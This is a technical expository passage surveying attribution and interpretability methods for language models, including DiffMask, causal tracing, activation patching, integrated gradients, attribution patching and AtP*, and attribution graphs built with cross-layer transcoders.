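Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a prediction. Trying every combination would take too long, so they trained a second network by reinforcement learning to choose which words to remove. If the label changed, the reward was one divided by the number of words removed. Otherwise it was zero. On hotel reviews, the network tended to remove phrases about the aspect being rated, such as the rooms or the location, though the evidence is a handful of sample reviews.

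*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral baseline for a model's internal values. Replacing a value with its average avoids this problem but requires choosing which texts to average over. The type of replacement can determine a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task, work better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. With replacements from other runs, circuits had this advantage in every model. With averages, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model. With zeros, it disappeared, and accuracy in the larger models fell almost to nothing.

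### DiffMask

A search for the smallest set of words that matters has a deeper flaw, which De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) call hindsight bias in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*. If a model gives the same answer without a token, it may still have used that token when it was there. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 gives the same answer as a long sequence with more 8s than 1s, so the search keeps one 8 and discards everything else. But the network was over 99 percent accurate, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s.

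Their method, DiffMask (short for "differentiable masking"), decides which tokens to drop by looking at the model's hidden states:

1. Run the model on the full text and record its hidden states.
2. At every layer up to a chosen one, let a small network read the hidden states so far and vote to keep or drop each token. One vote to drop a token is enough.
3. Replace the embedding of each dropped token with a filler vector *b*.
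4. Run the model again and compare the new output with the original.

Training adjusts the small networks and *b* together, over a whole dataset, to drop as many tokens as possible while the output stays about the same:

$$\min \sum_{x}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big] \le m, \qquad \hat x_i = z_i x_i + (1-z_i)\,b$$

Here $z_i$ is the mask entry for token *i*, *D* measures how far apart the two outputs are, and *m* is the largest difference allowed. The number of kept tokens changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. De Cao and colleagues therefore draw the masks at random during training, from a distribution that can produce exact zeros as well as values between 0 and 1. The expected number of kept tokens then changes smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works. After training, a token's attribution is its probability of being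 kept.

Optimization of this kind also beat reinforcement learning as a search method. De Cao and colleagues fitted a mask to each sentence separately and checked the results against an exhaustive search on sentences of up to 25 words. Their method found a smallest possible set for 33 percent of the sentences, compared with 9 percent for reinforcement learning.

DiffMask learns which tokens to drop. It does not fit a surrogate to predict the model's output, as LIME does with its linear formula, because the model itself computes the output for every mask. For the review "not bad film", LIME's equally weighted fit gives coefficients of 0.3, 0 and 0. A perfectly trained DiffMask would keep "not" and "bad" and drop "film", since only "film" can be removed without changing the probability. Its scores would identify the pair that the linear fit missed, but they would not show whether either word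 raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much.

On the counting task, DiffMask could not drop any tokens when its only input was the embeddings, because they don't show which digits the question is about. One layer later, it kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the rest. A version that masks hidden states instead of tokens matched the known correct attribution almost exactly, with an average divergence of 0.00. The divergence was 0.27 for both exact erasure and integrated gradients, and 0.18 and 0.24 for two methods that inject noise instead of erasing.

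Real tasks had no correct attribution to compare with, so De Cao and colleagues checked that a BERT sentiment classifier worked as well with masks as without. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 37.9 percent on full sentences, 38.3 percent with 46.3 percent of the tokens masked, and 38.9 percent with 67.6 percent of the hidden states masked. These scores show that the unmasked parts were sufficient. They are weaker evidence about what the classifier used in the full sentence, since a small network might keep an irrelevant token only because it was too simple to detect from the hidden states that the token was irrelevant.

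Masking tokens and masking hidden states can give opposite results for the same position. BERT adds marker tokens at the start and end of a sentence. DiffMask could drop both markers from the input, but their hidden states were the most important. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model uses the end marker's position to gather information from the rest of the sentence.

### Causal tracing

A different approach is to damage the input first and then see which hidden states can repair the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this method, called causal tracing, to find where a model recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it compares three runs:

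1. **Clean run.** Run the model normally, save every hidden state and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and let the model continue. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but put back the clean hidden state at one layer and one position. The later layers then compute as usual.

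Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a grid of scores. If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the correct answer in the three runs, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of state } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

The noise comes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings. It is only there to create a damaged run that restoring a state can repair. Meng and colleagues add noise to all the subject's tokens at once and compare every restored state with the same damaged run, so the differences between cells of the grid come from which state was restored.

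They traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, could complete correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, a total effect of 18.6 points before rounding. Restoring hidden states had the most effect at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring only the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

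To find out which part of the layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of the feed-forward networks and the attention blocks separately. Restoring one layer at a time had negligible effects, so they restored ten neighboring layers together. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for feed-forward networks and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

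Later work has found the same pattern in other kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including some that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the answer, although the early peak was weaker in the masked models. The study also used noise of three standard deviations, so it doesn't show whether the pattern depends on the noise.

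Finding an important layer may not show which part of it is responsible for the effect. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced two mixture-of-experts models. These models replace each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In Qwen3-30B, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51 percent of the recovery from restoring that layer's experts. In Mixtral, restoring the selected expert recovered less on average than restoring the other active expert. Restoring both active experts recovered more than restoring other pairs, so the effect came from the two together.

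### A word and a state

The grid from causal tracing is easy to misread because people naturally label its rows with words. In a made-up example using the Space Needle prompt, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60, and noise on "Space Needle" lowers it to 0.10. The first column of numbers shows each word's ordinary leave-one-out effect. The other columns show how much probability returns after restoring the state at that word's position.

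| Word | Drop if deleted | Restore embedding | Restore middle layer | Restore late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Needle | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| in | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| downtown | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Deleting "downtown" lowers the probability by 0.15, because the word makes the name of a city more likely. Restoring its embedding recovers nothing, because no noise was added to it. Restoring the late state at the same position recovers 0.45, but this recovery comes from information about the Space Needle that attention has brought there by that layer, not from the word "downtown".

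The middle-layer state at "Needle" already contains information from "Space", so its score of 0.30 can't be attributed to "Needle" alone either. The model may need both words to identify the building. We also can't add up a row to get the word's influence, because the same information can pass through several cells and would be counted more than once. The row for "The" is zero by construction, because noise on later words can't affect earlier positions in a left-to-right model. Its states are the same in both runs, so causal tracing would give it zeros even if the prediction depended on it heavily.

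An experimenter could instead use the same tools to score words, by adding noise to one word, restoring nothing and recording the fall in the probability of "Seattle". This would attribute the prediction to the input but would not identify where in the model the word had its effect.

Even the position of the most important states can vary between prompts. It is usually the last token of the subject, but when Meng and colleagues traced a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the important states were at "Windows".

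### Noise or swapped tokens

Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the corresponding part from another run. Instead of adding noise, researchers can produce a run with the wrong answer by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower", so that the model still gets ordinary text.

Meng and colleagues tried several other kinds of noise and got similar traces, as long as the noise was strong enough. With noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was too small to work with. They did not compare noise with swaps, but Zhang and Nanda (2023) did in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored feed-forward outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear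 peak around layer 16, which was hardly visible with swaps. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

This doesn't mean that noise always exaggerates. On some arithmetic prompts in GPT-J, swaps gave the sharper peak.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that the noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing the fact. They tested this in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified attention heads, called name movers, that copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Zhang and Nanda then replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which made "John" the right answer, and the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When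 they instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

They then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This fully recovered the gap between the two names' scores after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made one head in the first layer look harmful, although earlier work had found that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swaps whenever a suitable pair of prompts exists.

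The off-distribution explanation is convincing for the name movers, but it may not account for the whole difference on facts. A swap changes only the information that differs between the two subjects. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so a component that recognizes landmarks may produce nearly the same output for both. Restoring it would then change little, however much the answer depends on it. Noise also damages the information the subjects share, so some of the peak that appears with noise but not with swaps could come from components that do the same work for both subjects.

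Two further choices in Zhang and Nanda's experiments changed the results:

- **The number of layers restored together.** With noise, restoring three, five or ten layers at once gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues found for feed-forward networks therefore describe a block of ten layers and can't be divided among them.
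- **The measure of success.** A probability can't fall below zero, so if the damaged run already gives the right name a probability of 0.03, a component that suppresses the name has almost no room to show its effect. The difference between the logits of the right and wrong names doesn't have this limit.

Noise can also fail by making a model strongly confident in one particular class. This happened at every noise strength tried in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studied a transformer that classifies the debris of particle collisions. The effect reversed the sign of the gap between the clean and damaged runs, so the recovery scores could not be compared with those from realistic swaps. This model handles measurements instead of text, but the same could happen to any classifier that gives confident answers to strange inputs.

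### Restoring or inserting

Causal tracing puts clean states into a damaged run, but an experimenter can also put damaged states into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring clean states tests which states are sufficient to bring an answer back, while inserting damaged ones tests which are necessary to keep it.

The two can disagree completely. Imagine two components and an output that is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when both components are damaged:

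| How the components work | Restore one in the damaged run | Damage one in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | 0 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 0 |

Like the leave-one-out effect, the test in the right-hand column misses duplicates. Restoration can find them, but it misses components that only work together.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the gap exactly. Let $Y(a, b)$ be the output when the chosen component comes from run *a* and everything else that responds to the change of prompt comes from run *b*. With *c* for clean and *d* for damaged,

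$$\underbrace{Y(c,c) - Y(d,c)}_{\text{inserting}} = \underbrace{Y(c,d) - Y(d,d)}_{\text{restoring}} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is zero if the later layers just add the two changes. Otherwise, it can be larger when the two runs are further apart.

Restoring one name mover head in GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did, while inserting its damaged output lowered the difference by only 0.29. The head would have ranked twelfth by insertion alone.

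A comparison by Vaidyanathan and colleagues complicates the advice to use close swaps. When the swap only exchanged the two names, restoring and inserting ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. When they replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. But the close swap left all four induction heads, which help detect that a name has occurred before, outside the top 26 by insertion, while the unrelated names put one of them second. Using three different names removes the repetition, so the comparison exposes the heads that detect it. After the close swap, both prompts still contain a repeated name.

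No replacement is therefore best in general. A patching result describes a difference between two particular runs, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the other prompt, the direction of the patch and the measure.

### Combinations that never occur

Even a patch made entirely from ordinary runs can be off-distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. They also found similar shifts when they applied several common methods to real models.

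Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, activate a pathway that is never active on ordinary text, so the model may give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. A large distance between the patched state and any natural state did not work as a warning sign. On prompts where the model had to choose "he" or "she", the patched states in successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than those in other successes.

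Optimized interventions were the most vulnerable. On the same task, 81 to 100 percent of their successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways were of kinds that produce visibly abnormal activity in single units. Liu and Chen did not test DiffMask, but its filler vector is also optimized, so it could in principle use such a pathway to keep the output unchanged.

Planted pathways show what can happen but not how often, so Liu and Chen also tested unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successful interventions on a grammar task did, but only for an optimized intervention that Liu and Chen had barred from using the model's main signal. Their check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination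 is unusual.

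## Gradients and linear models of the internal computation

Deleting half of a text or overwriting a hidden state can push a model outside its normal range. A very small change to the input avoids this, and the output's response to it still shows how sensitive the model is to that part of the input. The gradient is the limit of this response as the change shrinks to nothing:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x + \varepsilon e_i) - f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

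For text, *x* lists all the numbers in the tokens' embeddings, and $e_i$ changes only the *i*-th number. Backpropagation requires white-box access, but it computes the slope for every number at once, so one forward and one backward pass replace thousands of separate perturbations.

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of components, each with its own slope. Gradient times input multiplies each component by its slope and adds up the products to give one score per token. Suppose we multiply a token's embedding by a number *m*, so that *m* = 1 leaves it intact and *m* = 0 replaces it with zeros. The score is the rate at which the output changes with *m* at *m* = 1. It therefore estimates the effect of zeroing the embedding, assuming that this rate stays constant as *m* falls from 1 to 0.

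That assumption can hold exactly for the made-up classifier of "not bad film". Suppose its formula, $0.5 - 0.1\,z_{\text{not}} - 0.4\,z_{\text{bad}} + 0.8\,z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{bad}}$, also applies when a word is only partly present. The slopes at the full review are 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", the same as the leave-one-out effects. They match because the formula is linear in each word when the other stays fixed, which is rarely true of neural networks.

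### Averaging slopes or fitting a line

The gradient at one point can be unrepresentative, since a network's output may fluctuate sharply over short distances. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares SmoothGrad with Continuous LIME, a variant of LIME for inputs that can take any value. (MExGen's C-LIME is a different method.) Continuous LIME adds the same kind of noise but records the model's outputs instead of its gradients, then fits a linear model by least squares, with no kernel or penalty.

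Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with unlimited samples, both methods give component *i* the attribution

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

where *a* is the noisy input, drawn from a normal distribution around *x* with variance σ² in every component. For Continuous LIME, this is the usual least-squares slope, the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, which equates this ratio with a function's average slope under normal noise.

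SmoothGrad usually needs fewer samples than Continuous LIME, because each sample gives SmoothGrad a slope for every component but gives Continuous LIME only a single output. Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds in which the number of samples grows with $\log d$ for SmoothGrad and with $d \log d$ for Continuous LIME, where *d* is the number of components. SmoothGrad also converged faster in their experiments, and both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest.

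The theorem does not cover the version of LIME that deletes words. Normal noise makes small changes to an embedding in every direction, while deletion removes the whole word at once. The two kinds of perturbation can give very different results even for a function of one variable.

### When the slope is zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example:

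$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Suppose a function rises linearly from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays flat. If the input is 2 and removing it means setting it to 0, removal lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient times input is zero too. Averaging the gradient over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does, hardly helps. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 2 percent of the noisy inputs fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is about 0.02. A sentiment classifier can behave like this when a review contains more praise than it takes to bring the positive score to its maximum.

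Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full effect of removal. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

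For "not bad film", with an empty review as the baseline, both words go from absent (α = 0) to present (α = 1) together. The slope for "not" is −0.1 + 0.8α, which averages 0.3, and the slope for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.8α, which averages 0. These averages equal the Shapley values, but integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ for other functions. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

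"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests using a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. This vector isn't the embedding of any word, and the points between it and the input generally aren't either, so the integral may include slopes at points unlike the inputs the model normally handles. Integrated gradients fixes the problem of flat regions by moving away from the input, but this gives up some of the advantage of small perturbations.

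Integrated gradients needs white-box access but describes only the relation between input and output. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output on every input get the same attributions, even if they compute those outputs differently.

### Different neighborhoods, different losses

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) places all these methods in one framework, local function approximation. Each method fits a linear model *g* to the original model *f* by minimizing an average loss over some neighborhood of the input. The methods differ in how they generate the neighborhood and in whether *g* has to match the outputs or the slopes of *f*.

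| Method | Neighborhood | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous LIME | Input plus normal noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normal noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Masks, weighted by the proximity kernel | Outputs |
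| KernelSHAP | Masks, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Leave-one-out | One part at a time | Outputs |

Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can be accurate everywhere unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Even if a linear function fits the model well in one neighborhood, its error in some other neighborhood is at least as large as the distance between the model and the closest linear function overall. If the model is linear, that distance is zero and one explanation can be accurate in every neighborhood. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the related argument that, without assumptions about how simple or robust a model is, common local explanations tell a user nothing about it beyond the prediction.

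The framework also shows two weaknesses in LIME. LIME's surrogate takes zeros and ones while the model may take continuous inputs, so Han and colleagues don't count fitting the surrogate as true function approximation. They also know of no LIME implementation that sets aside some perturbed inputs to check the fit, so the surrogate could overfit a small sample.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were linear. This rules out some poor methods, but someone explaining a nonlinear model still has to decide which neighborhood to use. To find out how the model behaves without a particular word, for example, they need a neighborhood that includes inputs without that word.

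### Attribution patching

A gradient can also estimate the results of activation patching, which requires a new run for every hidden state it replaces. Let *h* be the state in the run we want to change, *h′* the replacement, and *f* the output. To first order,

$$f(h') - f(h) \approx (h' - h) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}$$

The right-hand side is the attribution patching score. Suppose *h* is (1, 2), *h′* is (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). Then *h′* − *h* is (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2.

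Attribution patching needs only two forward passes, which provide *h* and *h′* for every position and component, and one backward pass, which provides every gradient. Nanda calculates in *Attribution Patching* that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs.

The run in which we take the gradient determines which experiment the score approximates. Nanda takes it in the corrupted run, which estimates the effect of restoring a clean state. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take it in the clean run, which estimates the effect of inserting a corrupted state. The two experiments can give different results, so the scores can differ too.

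The scores are additive within a layer, so the score for an attention block is the sum of the scores for its heads. This means the method cannot detect two heads that matter only together. The approximation is worse for larger changes. Nanda found it decent for the outputs of individual heads and bad for whole hidden states. He recommends it for generating hypotheses, which researchers can then check by real patching.

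In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used the same approximation to score connections between components, again with two forward passes and one backward pass. Removing the lowest-scoring connections identified circuits better than existing automated methods did.

### Saturation and cancellation

Attribution patching can give a near-zero score to a very important component. Kramár and colleagues identified two causes and corrected for them in a method called AtP\*.

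Attention weights can saturate, like the one-variable function above. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 8 and 0, so the first gets a weight of 0.9997. If replacing the first token's key lowers its score to 0, its weight falls to 0.5. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of about 0.0003, so the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.003. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

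The second cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the linear approximation estimates the indirect effect as −0.99, a 10 percent error, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* runs the backward pass once per layer, blocks the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate rises to 1.00, so the component no longer looks unimportant.

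Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted how many runs each took to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. One alternative, close to an internal version of LIME, patched random sets of components and scored each component by the average effect of the sets that included it minus the average effect of the sets that did not. Attribution patching outperformed this and the other alternatives, and AtP\* found important components that plain attribution patching missed.

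These tests measured how well AtP\* ranks components, but not how close its scores are to the true effects. The scores can therefore help choose which components to patch, but they cannot replace the results of patching. AtP\* may also miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues patch random sets of low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on what it missed. They are less confident in the approximation for whole layers and suggest ordinary patching for those.

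### A replacement model for one prompt

Attribution patching scores each component but does not show what it represents or how it affects the next one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to show both with attribution graphs, which map the steps of a model's computation on one prompt. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Individual units in a feed-forward network often respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward networks using learned features. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. A penalty keeps most features at zero, so only about a hundred are active per token. Many have a recognizable meaning, such as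 the word "Digital" or an acronym the model is about to write.

Replacing all the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a complete replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The test set was difficult because it contained only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Still, errors compound from layer to layer, and an explanation of the replacement model would be of little use when its answer differs from the original's.

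To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. Replace the feed-forward networks with the transcoder, and add the difference between each true output and the transcoder's version as a constant error term.
3. Freeze the attention weights, and the factors by which the model rescales its hidden states, at their recorded values.

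The second step makes every internal value and the final output match the original exactly. The third removes most of the nonlinearity. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of values, and once the weights are constants, it is linear in the hidden states. The input $h_t$ to a feature *t* is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms:

$$h_t = \sum_s u_s\, w_{st}$$

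Here $u_s$ is the activation of source *s* (1 for an embedding or error term), and the transcoder weights, model weights and frozen attention determine $w_{st}$. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that $h_t$ must exceed for a feature to be active. The products $u_s w_{st}$ are the edges of the attribution graph.

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from those features to "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues prune the graphs to make them readable. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about 20 percent of the explained behavior.

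### How it differs from LIME

LIME and the local replacement model both stand in for a complicated model near one input, but they get their numbers in different ways.

| | LIME | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| What is fitted | Word coefficients, anew for each text, to the outputs for masked versions | A transcoder, once, to feed-forward outputs on billions of tokens |
| Exact by construction | Nothing, not even the original prediction | All internal values and the output on the original prompt |
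| What it leaves unexplained | The misfit of the linear formula | The error terms and the choice of attention weights |
| How to test it | Predict the output for new masks | Change features in the original model and compare the effects |

The exact match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. Even a transcoder with random weights would match exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are computed for that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

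The share of the computation that runs through the error terms is a more informative measure. In one example graph, 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error terms. With features from a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37 percent came from the tokens.

### Testing a graph by changing features

An attribution graph predicts the effect of changing a feature, and Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one path in the graph handles the last digits and others handle the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the graph predicts. The new last digit did not always match the remaining digit added to itself. It did in this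 case, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

To check the graphs more broadly, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model and compared how the hidden states moved. One layer later, the two movements pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies then grew, and after many layers the replacement model predicted the effects much less accurately, especially their size.

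Some of this agreement comes from the design of the test. Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention weights in the original model too, so a direct effect of one feature on another was nearly certain to appear. The test is more informative about whether the effect continues through a second and third feature. They also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, and usually reported results for the choice of layers that had the largest effect. The case studies are therefore good evidence that the main paths exist, but weaker evidence about their strength.

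Researchers at several organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. On easier material, the replacement model can agree with the original far more than 50 percent of the time. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the full replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time on the study's own prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes this agreement from how closely a transcoder reproduces the feed-forward outputs, and treats the agreement as important because a replacement model should be able to explain the behavior by itself.

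### What the graphs miss

Freezing attention leaves out why the model attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that "Aunt" came just before it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter next to 1945 but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

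Error terms can also hide the computation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error terms from another kind of graph built from learned features severely disrupts the model.

A transcoder may also compute the right values differently from the original model. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the original model really builds up the signal step by step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*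 demonstrates this error in a small logical model whose workings were known. The transcoder turned a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step computations with the same outputs. The usual penalty on active features encourages this, because skipping the intermediate steps takes fewer features. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behavior.

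*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph explains the substitute model first, and that comparing outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same answer. Changing features in the original model is a stronger check, because a substitute that misrepresents the original's computation will tend to predict effects that don't occur.

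## Whether internal perturbation is more direct

White-box methods seem to have an obvious advantage over LIME, because they can change how a model uses a word while leaving the word in place. Deiseroth and colleagues argued that AtMan therefore avoids the distribution shift that comes with obscuring the input. Spelled out, the argument for working inside the model has five steps:

1. An attribution should report a token's influence in the prompt as it stands.
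2. Deleting the token also changes the grammar, the length of the text and the positions of later tokens.
3. Changing attention scores or hidden states leaves the text intact.
4. The change in the output therefore reflects the model's use of that token and nothing else.
5. Internal perturbation also takes fewer runs than sampling random masks.

"Direct" can mean three things here. A method may need few estimation steps to get from measurements to scores, it may intervene close to the mechanism that produced the output, or its result may be close to what the user wants to know. A method is often direct in some of these senses but not others. For example, patching one attention head measures a mechanism without any estimation, but it won't help a user decide which sentence to cut from a prompt.

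### Small changes and few runs

Step 1 is a reason to make small changes, whether to the text or to the model's internal state. It counts against LIME and ContextCite because their coefficients average over prompts with about half of the text missing. It also counts against AT2, which uses the model's attention weights but learns how to combine them from prompts that have lost half their tokens. It doesn't count against the leave-one-out effect, which also deletes text but compares the full prompt with versions missing only one part, and needs no surrogate. AtMan is the same calculation with suppression in place of deletion.

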